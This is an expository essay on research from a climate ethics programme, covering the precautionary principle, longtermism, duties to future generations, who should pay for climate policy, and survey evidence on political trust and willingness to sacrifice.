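The obvious alternative is the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, UN member states agreed to an influential version of it, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) finds this close to a truism, since no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before acting. Defenders of the principle usually want something stronger, a rule for choosing between risky policies that can override cost-benefit analysis.

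Most of them also accept some trade-offs. Stefánsson gives the example of artificial intelligence. Many scholars have warned that it could cause a catastrophe, yet most people support AI research because they expect safer roads and better medical diagnoses. If even a tiny increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit, the principle would forbid nearly everything. So its defenders have to ignore either small differences in risk or risks below some threshold. Stefánsson proves that each option conflicts with a condition that a good rule for public policy should satisfy.

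One rule ignores small differences in risk but requires us to prefer the safer of two policies if the other makes a catastrophe sufficiently more likely. Stefánsson combines this rule with Transitivity, which the population theorems also assume, and with a condition called Weak Archimedes. Under Weak Archimedes, a better chance of ordinary benefits can at least make up for some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of a catastrophe.

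The proof needs only comparisons of likelihood, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose a difference of two percentage points counts as sufficient, and the original policy carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each step raises the risk by half a point and adds a benefit large enough to make up for it. After four steps the risk is 3 per cent. By Weak Archimedes no step makes things worse, so by Transitivity the last policy is at least as good as the original. But the risk has risen by two points, so the precautionary rule requires us to prefer the original.

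The philosopher Martin Peterson had proved a similar result in 2006, using the stronger assumption that a benefit can *exactly* balance an increase in risk. Daniel Steel, who defends the principle, objected that no one can judge that balance exactly with only rough categories like "good" and "catastrophic". Stefánsson's weaker condition avoids that objection.

A rule with a threshold can satisfy Transitivity, but it conflicts with what Stefánsson calls Sub-alternative Dominance, the principle that one alternative is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good in each of its separate parts and the parts do not interact. Suppose the threshold is a 1 per cent risk, and each of three farm chemicals carries a risk of 0.4 per cent and enough benefits to justify it. Under the rule, a regulator should approve each chemical considered alone but not all three, because together they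 carry a risk of about 1.2 per cent. To apply the rule safely, the regulator would have to consider together every chemical for which anyone will ever seek approval.

Intransitive preferences are a serious fault in a decision rule. The conflict over the chemicals seems less damaging, and perhaps a regulator should look at the total risk. Stefánsson later acknowledged that many other rules run into similar conflicts when small harms add up. The results also do not apply if one cannot say which outcomes are likelier than others, or if the principle is only advice on how to frame a decision. In reply to Stefánsson, Steel took the results as a list of what defenders of precaution must reject.

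Boyer-Kassem (2019), in *Comment*, challenged the scope of the results using judgment aggregation, the study of how a group should combine its members' opinions on connected questions. The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches (2021), and later Steel and Bartha (2023), gave a fuller reply that gives up Weak Archimedes. On their model, one always picks the policy with the lowest probability of catastrophe and considers ordinary costs and benefits only if those probabilities are equal. This gives consistent rankings and satisfies every axiom of standard expected utility theory except continuity, the one that guarantees trade-offs.

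Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, asks where such a model puts the line between catastrophe and ordinary harm. A government might count 1,000 extra patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its experts agree that avoiding a lockdown would lead to at most 999, and the government judges the economic gain worth it. Then an expert whom few people trust suggests that the number might be 1,000. If there is any chance that this is right, no economic gain can justify avoiding the lockdown, even though the difference is a single patient. If the government makes the line vague instead, its choices may go in a circle, or it may find that no option is permissible.

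A sharp line is easier to defend for something like human extinction, as Stefánsson grants for the sake of argument. Stefánsson also accepts that the model may work better in practice than trying to calculate probabilities that nobody knows. The dispute is therefore partly about what a decision rule is for. Someone who wants a workable guide for emergencies can accept an odd result at the boundary more easily than someone who wants to know which policy is best.

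Ignoring very small risks altogether is no easier to justify. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that any such rule either leads people to ignore risks they should consider or is too demanding for people with limited time and information. For example, if a policy will kill one person in a million at random, each individual's risk is tiny, but someone is certain to die.

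### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The arguments so far assume that one can list the possible outcomes, which is often unrealistic for climate policy. On the standard Bayesian account of learning, people divide their confidence among all the possibilities and revise it as evidence comes in. But they have no probability to revise for a possibility they have never thought of. Steele and Stefánsson extended this account to growing awareness (the discovery of new possibilities) and applied it to environmental decisions.

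Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires people to keep the ratio between their old probabilities fixed when they learn of a new possibility. Suppose a coastal planner thinks a small rise in sea level is 60 per cent likely and a large one 40 per cent likely. A scientist then describes a third possibility, the sudden collapse of an ice sheet, and the planner gives it 10 per cent. One natural rule is to keep the old ratio by shrinking the other figures to 54 and 36 per cent. That seems right if the discovery has no bearing on the ratio. But the planner may also conclude that ice is less stable than expected, which would make a large rise more likely relative to a small one.

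Deciding what to do is harder *before* the discovery, when one suspects that something is missing but cannot say what. For example, solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might make a warming catastrophe less likely and some unforeseen disaster more likely. Stefánsson thinks one could still reasonably judge that the reduction in known danger outweighs the increase in unknown danger. With no full list of outcomes, this judgement relies on general knowledge of how new technologies and complex systems behave. In 2018 Stefánsson also wrote that nobody had yet formulated a plausible and precise decision rule for such situations.

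### How much does the far future matter?

Most economic studies of climate change give little attention to what happens after the next century or two. In its 2021 self-evaluation, the Institute for Futures Studies credits Greaves with laying the groundwork for asking whether such studies go wrong by leaving out the value that humanity could lose far beyond 2100. Roussos started a spin-off project on this question and the foundations of longtermism, with funding from Longview Philanthropy.

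Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in decisions made today. According to the account of Greaves's work in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Longtermism*, the strong form holds that effects on the very far future are among the most important considerations in many important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill argued for strong longtermism in *The case for strong longtermism* (2019), a paper issued by Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The climate ethics program* includes it in a selection of the programme's publications.

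The central idea is that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and that some present choices could affect all of them. If humanity's survival would allow 100 trillion people to live, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 100 million lives in expectation. Few projects that help people alive now could match that.

There are several ways to resist this. A pure time preference of 1 per cent a year reduces the weight of well-being a thousand years away to about one part in 21,000, but anyone who finds such discounting unfair cannot use this objection. One could also refuse to act on tiny probabilities, though Stefánsson and Lundgren's argument makes that hard to defend on principle. Growing awareness raises a more practical doubt. If planners cannot list the possible outcomes of a policy for this century, it is unclear how anyone could estimate its effects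 over the next million years, or even tell whether they would be good.

The most common objection to longtermism is that it needs total utilitarianism. Critics prefer the view that adding good lives is neutral. Campbell and Torpman (2023) report in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 5* that Steele rejects this objection, arguing that conclusions about threats to humanity's future do not depend greatly on total utilitarianism. Even without it, our predictions about people who might exist later affect the strength of our reasons, including our reasons for actions that affect people alive now.

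John Broome has raised a problem for neutrality that supports the same conclusion. Suppose a policy makes present people slightly worse off and also leads to many extra lives. If adding those lives makes the world neither better nor worse nor exactly as good, then the policy as a whole may also make the world neither better nor worse, despite the loss to present people. We therefore can't simply leave the extra people out of the calculation. Rejecting total utilitarianism is not enough to justify ignoring the far future, though this doesn't show that preventing extinction should come first.

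### Does extinction wrong the dead?

Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard give a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on counting future lives. They argue that letting humanity die out would wrong past people, even if everyone now alive consented and people who never come to exist could not complain. Many past people made sacrifices for those who would come after them. Preventing extinction makes those sacrifices more worthwhile, and squandering them wrongs the people who made them.

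Finneron-Burns made two criticisms. One is that it is unclear what it takes for a sacrifice to achieve its benefits. Someone who died fighting for the freedom of later generations may have succeeded if those generations were free, even if the last of them chose to have no children. The other is that the argument seems to assume that coming into existence is itself a benefit, so that past sacrifices do more good the more people follow. Kaczmarek and Beard defended their view in a reply for Campbell and Torpman's volume.

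The answer probably depends on what past people were trying to achieve. The argument is strongest where they meant to contribute to something without a planned end, such as a science or a culture, and weaker where they meant to help their own children and grandchildren. Even if it succeeds, it supports a more modest conclusion than strong longtermism. How much we owe the dead depends on what they gave up, so the debt does not grow with the trillions of people who might live later. Nor is it obvious that this debt would outweigh the urgent needs of the living.

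### From climate to new technologies

By its last volume, the programme's work on future people extended well beyond climate. In that volume, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns discuss justice in a "post-work future". They accept, for the sake of argument, forecasts that technology will automate most work, and ask what people would lose. Of the five benefits of work they consider, four, such as income, could come from elsewhere. The fifth, contributing to society, is tied to work itself because they define work as activity that meets other people's needs, with or without pay. They suggest that even this benefit may matter less in such a world. Their conclusion about sharing care work depends on the claim that technology is less able to take it over, so the conclusion would be much weaker if machines learned to provide care that people were happy to receive.

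IFFS also set up the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, which ran from 2023 to 2025 with funding through the organisation Effective Giving. Its topics included social collapse, the management of outer space, planning under great uncertainty, and whether a computer emulation of a mind would be the same person as the original. Karim Jebari, a philosopher who had written about sex selection with Kolk for the programme's fifth volume, led the centre at first. Roussos led it later, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research*. Arrhenius, Campbell, Mosquera and Stefánsson also worked on both projects. Jebari was developing an educational board game within Mimir to bring research findings to policymakers, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Karim Jebari*.

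A newer centre, PRESCIENT, studies the social consequences of emerging technologies, mainly artificial intelligence but also biotechnology, quantum computing and robotics. Arrhenius leads it with the sociologist Pontus Strimling, who had co-written a paper on climate change denial with Jylhä for the climate programme's second volume. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *PRESCIENT*, the other researchers include Bykvist, Stefánsson, Kolk, Fairbrother and Roussos from the climate programme, and Jebari and the computer scientist Anders Sandberg from Mimir.

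PRESCIENT combines ethics and decision theory with forecasting and policy analysis, much as the climate programme brought philosophers together with social scientists. The climate programme had no laboratory, but PRESCIENT plans one where engineers build and test tools. It also plans to use decision theory for choices under "radical uncertainty", the kind of problem Steele, Stefánsson and Roussos had worked on for climate policy.

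## Who should pay for climate policy, and will people accept the cost?

If high emissions do not harm the people who would never have existed without them, it is unclear what claim those people could have on anyone now alive. This is the non-identity problem again, and it comes up before any question about how to share the cost. One response is that an act can wrong people without leaving them worse off.

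### Justifying emissions to future people

In *What We Owe to Future People*, Finneron-Burns (2024) develops this response from the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Finneron-Burns (2015) explains in an Oxford thesis of the same title that we wrong people when we fail to consider their interests and cannot justify our actions to them with acceptable reasons.

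In the low fuel tax example, someone born into the hotter world can complain that earlier people ignored their interests. The complaint is about how earlier people treated them, so it does not depend on their being worse off. Future people also do not have to offer anything in return, as they would if justice were a matter of cooperation for mutual advantage.

One can still ask why anyone would reject a principle to which they owe a life worth living. The philosopher Rahul Kumar answers that objections belong to "standpoints", types of position that different people could occupy. But Andersson, Arrhenius and Campbell argue in Campbell and Torpman's volume that it is hard to say what counts as a single standpoint. They also think Scanlon's theory has trouble with choices between whole populations, and that it can avoid the usual problems of adding up well-being only by creating worse ones.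 So contractualism is more convincing as an account of why wasteful emissions are wrong than as a guide to how many people there should be.

John Rawls's version of contractualism has a different problem. Rawls asks what principles people would choose in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their class, talents and generation. They do know, however, that they are all contemporaries. Arrhenius and Andersson point out in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations* that nothing then stops them from agreeing that nobody owes later generations anything. They lose nothing by this, because earlier generations have already saved or failed to save.

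Rawls's first solution was to assume that everyone in the original position cares about someone in the next generation. This does not obviously protect the generation after that, since the best way to help one's children may be to use up resources that one's grandchildren will need. Rawls may have had a chain in mind, in which a grandfather cares about his son, who cares about his daughter. But even then future people count only because someone now alive cares about them, not as free and equal persons.

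Arrhenius and Andersson also find a deeper bias towards the present. In Rawls's later work, the original position itself is based on beliefs that citizens of a liberal democracy already share. Future people have no part in those beliefs and may hold different ones. This particular objection does not apply to Scanlon's theory, because what is reasonable to reject does not depend on what one society believes. Finneron-Burns likewise concludes in a thesis that no plausible version of the original position can include future people, and turns to Scanlon's theory instead.

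### Should polluters pay?

If emissions can wrong people, the obvious candidates to pay are those who emitted too much, as the polluter pays principle requires. This principle is a form of corrective justice, which is concerned with putting right a wrong or an undeserved gain. The most common objection is that for most of industrial history nobody could have known that emissions were dangerous. Many philosophers therefore count only emissions since 1990, when the IPCC published its first report.

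Bowman challenges this in a paper for Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 2* (2020). Bowman considers a man who comes home and flips a light switch. Through a freak series of coincidences, this releases electricity in the house next door and badly burns his neighbour. Normally we would not make him pay. But if he cares so little about the neighbour that he would have flipped the switch even if he had known, to avoid losing $50 on some shares, then his ignorance made no difference to what he did. Had he known, he would have owed compensation, so excusing him would let him benefit from luck at his neighbour's expense.

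Bowman thinks many states are in this man's position. Between 1990 and 2012, when they did know, global emissions rose by about 2 per cent a year. This suggests that they would also have emitted too much before 1990 if they had known then. The inference is open to doubt, because by 1990 their economies already depended on fossil fuels, while a country just starting to industrialise might have avoided that dependence cheaply. This doubt seems serious for the nineteenth century but much less so for the 1970s and 1980s, when rich countries already depended on coal and oil. Bowman also has to assume that a state can owe something for what it did generations ago, although the taxpayers who would pay had no say in it.

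Another objection would excuse even some emissions after 1990. Carmen Pavel argues that there is no such thing as emitting too much until a law settles how to balance the benefits of polluting activities against the harm. Paul Bou-Habib thinks there is a right amount, but that states could not have been expected to work out their own shares without an international institution. On Bou-Habib's view, liability starts only in 2008, with the first commitment period of the Kyoto Protocol. This would excuse up to 119.5 billion tonnes of carbon emitted since 1990. (Both make an exception for extreme emissions.)

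Duus-Otterström replies that states had a duty to help bring such laws about. A state that cuts its emissions helps by reassuring others that they will not be acting alone, and by showing that it is serious and that cuts are affordable. A state is therefore typically liable if it knew or should have known that emitting less would make just regulation more likely, and if it could have emitted less at a reasonable cost. The United States increased its emissions by roughly 16 per cent between 1990 and 2007 and did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. We can conclude that it failed in this duty without knowing its exact fair share.

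This reply seems right, but it changes the principle so that states pay for obstructing an agreement. Their emissions are only a rough measure of that obstruction. A tonne of emissions may count for more if it comes from a country that others watch closely, and a high emitter could in theory make up for its emissions through diplomacy.

### Should those who benefited pay?

Many polluters are dead, but some of the wealth they created remains. Under the beneficiary pays principle, people who now have that wealth should help pay for climate policy, even if they did nothing wrong. In Mosquera and Torpman's volume, Page asks whether private law can support this principle and distinguishes two kinds of claim.

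Unjust enrichment involves a faulty transfer, as when someone pays the same debt twice. The recipient has done nothing wrong but must give the money back. It is hard to say what was faulty about the profits from fossil fuels. Benefiting at someone else's expense is not enough, since I owe you nothing if heat from your flat rises and warms mine. People also have a defence if they can show they spent the gain in good faith or paid a fair price for it, which would protect many who hold such wealth today.

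Wrongful enrichment is a gain from a breach of duty, such as using someone's property for profit without permission. Those who gain this way have fewer defences and generally have to give up the whole profit, but most emissions were legal.

Page therefore proposes a moral principle, "immoral enrichment", modelled on the second kind of claim. Large companies and states kept profiting from the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb greenhouse gases after they understood the science. Page compares this to selling water from a shrinking public lake that others depend on. An international fund, financed by a windfall tax on large corporations, could return the profits to everyone with an equal claim to the atmosphere.

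This solution gives up much of what made the original principle attractive. Page accepts that the narrowed principle may not cover profits made in excusable ignorance, which include much of the inherited wealth that the polluter pays principle also missed. In the final report, Arrhenius says that both principles withstand objections better than people commonly assume. That is fair if it means that corrective justice has a place in sharing the costs, but Duus-Otterström and Page defend narrower principles than the ones their critics attacked.

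### Should future generations pay?

Broome and the economist Duncan Foley propose instead that the people who will benefit from climate policy should pay for it. Suppose that cutting emissions would cost people now alive 10 units and spare later generations damage worth 30. Present people could make the cuts and invest 10 units less in roads and buildings, so that their consumption stays the same. If the lost investment would have been worth 15 to later generations, those generations would still gain 15, and nobody would have made a sacrifice. A World Climate Bank would organise this by issuing debt over periods of about 300 years.

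Broome concedes that such a scheme perpetuates injustice, but thinks that moral appeals have failed and that governments will act sooner if it costs their citizens nothing. Gardiner criticises the proposal at length in Campbell and Torpman's volume. Everyone could gain from the scheme, but that does not make it likely that they will. A government might borrow in the name of the climate and spend the money on consumption, or on projects it would have carried out anyway, and future people could not stop it.

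Gardiner's other main criticism applies even if the bank works as intended. The proposal compares later generations' lives with what they would suffer if nobody acted, which could be catastrophic. In the example above, present people could demand compensation that takes 29 of later generations' 30 units, and everyone would still be better off than without the deal. A world that is 3 or 4°C warmer and heavily in debt could also count as an improvement. If the scheme relies on self-interest, it is unclear why present people would ask for less.

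These are strong objections to a bank whose only rule is that present people must not lose, but weaker objections to borrowing in general. Gardiner does not rule out a contribution from future generations, and proposes a Climate Justice World Bank that would have to follow principles of justice between generations.

### How much may each person emit, and who counts as the emitter?

Sharing the costs also requires a view on how much each person may emit. Egalitarians favour equal shares, while sufficientarians think everyone should be able to emit enough for a decent life. Arrhenius reports that the disagreement largely depends on whether one starts from a predefined carbon budget.

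If the world may emit 20 billion tonnes a year and there are 10 billion people, every extra tonne for one person is a tonne less for someone else, so two tonnes each is the natural starting point. Without a fixed total, one can start with what each person needs and add it up. Someone in a cold place without clean energy may need three tonnes, and someone elsewhere only one. But if the needs add up to more than the world can safely emit, a sufficientarian has to decide who gets less than they need. Sufficientarians face a similar difficulty over costs, which Huseby discusses in Mosquera and Torpman's volume. If inequality doesn't matter among people who have enough, it seems acceptable to put the burden on those who have barely enough instead of on the rich.

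Each country's responsibility also depends on how emissions are counted. If a factory in Bangladesh makes a shirt for a customer in Sweden, the usual method counts the emissions in Bangladesh. Counting them in Sweden would be fairer in one respect, since it would assign more responsibility to richer people. It would also stop rich countries from appearing to cut emissions when they have only moved production abroad. The drawback, according to Arrhenius, is that states would be responsible for more emissions that they cannot regulate directly. Sweden, for example, has only indirect influence over factories in Bangladesh.

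### Should future people have a vote?

Present voters decide climate policy, although future people have at least as much at stake. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Arrhenius reports that applying this principle across generations can lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

One can reconstruct the argument as a vote. Suppose one policy leads to ten billion people with excellent lives, and another to a trillion other people whose lives are barely worth living. The choice of policy determines which of these people exist, so it seems to affect all of them. If each of them votes for the policy under which they exist, the trillion win. Giving more votes to those with more at stake would only raise the number of people with barely worthwhile lives needed to win. If each person with an excellent life gets 150 votes and everyone else gets one,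 the ten billion beat the trillion but would lose to two trillion.

The argument depends on counting people who might never exist as affected. In Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen's volume, Bykvist and Campbell reject something close to this, arguing that we can have obligations to future generations without giving merely possible people any moral standing. Giving votes only to those who will actually exist does not help much either. Whichever policy wins, the people it creates would have voted for it, so we cannot use the principle to choose between policies.

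The usual proposals are more modest, such as an ombudsman or a council that speaks for future generations. Caney, who worked on democratic reform for the programme, thinks these are not enough unless governments also deal with the causes of short-term thinking. The final report reaches the same conclusion and adds that people will probably need economic security and decision makers will probably need to stop discounting future well-being. The need for economic security is plausible, because someone who is behind with the rent cannot afford a higher fuel bill even if an ombudsman publicises what the law will do in 2100.

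### What do people say they would give up?

*How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2020) suggests that many people resist climate policies because they doubt the policies will work, rather than because of what they cost. If so, a climate bank would not persuade them, because it is meant to overcome objections to the cost by postponing payment.

They tested this with surveys in four countries in 2019. *Governing for Future Generations* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2021) reports the results in full. Respondents first said how much they thought and cared about people not yet born, and whether they would accept a lower standard of living for those people's sake. The researchers then randomly assigned them to questions about reducing either global warming or the national debt, some of which mentioned a particular method, such as higher taxes.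 Debt was a useful comparison because it also shifts costs to later generations but tends to worry people on the political right more.

In the table, the first three percentages are the shares who answered 5 or more on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Country | Respondents | Care about future people | Trust parliament | Confident that policies would help | Expect living standards to rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
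| Sweden | 1,084 | 74% | 56% | 54% | 29% |
| Spain | 1,298 | 83% | 55% | 64% | 23% |
| South Korea | 1,176 | 54% | 28% | 64% | 52% |
| China | 1,165 | 95% | 93% | 87% | 83% |

Most people say they care at least moderately, although the first column includes those who chose the midpoint. Within each country, support for both climate and debt policies was more strongly linked to political trust than to concern for future people. Trust seems to matter mainly because trusting people are more confident that the policies will work. Once the researchers accounted for this confidence and for willingness to sacrifice, the link between trust and support shrank by 70 per cent. Willingness to sacrifice, however, depended more on concern for future people than on trust.

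One part of the study was an experiment in which some respondents rated how much future people would benefit if the government succeeded in reducing warming or debt, while others rated the benefit if it only said it was introducing policies to do so. In Sweden, Spain and South Korea, people expected less benefit from the announcement, while in China it made no difference. This is good evidence that people doubt official promises, but weaker evidence that they distrust the government, because even someone with great faith in the government should expect more from a success than from a plan.

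The most surprising result is that respondents who expected living standards to rise were more willing to sacrifice in all four countries, whereas the usual economic case for discounting implies that they should be less willing. Fairbrother and colleagues think this is because optimists are more confident that sacrifices will achieve something. Optimists also supported the policies more, although for climate policy this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for confidence and willingness to sacrifice. That fits their explanation, in which optimism increases support by making people more confident and more willing.

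The final report goes further and concludes that people do not discount future people's well-being as such, but the surveys do not show this. They tested whether people care less about descendants who will be *richer*, not whether they give well-being less weight because it comes later. Someone could be optimistic and generous and still have a strong pure time preference.

### Is more trust the answer?

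Arrhenius concludes in the final report that political trust is worth promoting, because people who have it are more willing to make sacrifices for later generations. The survey evidence for this has several weaknesses. The respondents came from online panels, and many were unusually well educated. In China, 86 per cent had some education beyond secondary school. People may also exaggerate their concern for others in surveys, and some in China may hesitate to criticise the authorities. Above all, trust was not randomly assigned, so something else may explain the link. People who like active government, for example, may both trust parliament and support its policies, and the surveys did not ask about ideology or party. An earlier British experiment by Fairbrother gives stronger evidence that trust affects support for environmental taxes.

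Where officials are corrupt or incompetent, distrust is reasonable, and persuading people to give it up would make them easier to exploit. So even if trust does cause support, it does not follow that governments should simply try to raise trust. Fairbrother and colleagues give better advice, which is to raise confidence in the policies or the trustworthiness of the institutions behind them.

A later survey suggests that people may also accept institutions that make trust less necessary. Fairbrother (2024), in *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*, asked people in Sweden, Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria and the United States about ten possible institutions. The more popular ones included expert councils, parliamentary seats reserved for members under 35, a duty on legislators to debate how new laws would affect future generations, and a right to sue governments that fail to protect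 them. The more punitive options were especially popular in the poorer countries, perhaps because people there trust the courts to hold politicians to account. Lowering the voting age to 15 was unpopular, as was making future generations pay for policies that benefit them. The latter is a problem for the climate bank, whose main appeal was political. More trusting people were again more positive about the proposals in general.

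The cost of a policy still matters, especially to people who distrust politicians. Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025), in *How do Europeans want to fight climate change?*, surveyed opinion on 16 climate policies in four European countries, including taxes, bans, regulations and subsidies. They randomly varied the wording to make the same policy seem to cost more or less. People with low political trust were less supportive of most policies and reacted most strongly to the implied costs. The researchers think this helps explain why carbon taxes are so unpopular, since a tax has an obvious cost and people have to trust the government to make it worthwhile. A government that cannot quickly earn more trust may do better to start with policies that cost households less, even if economists would prefer a tax.
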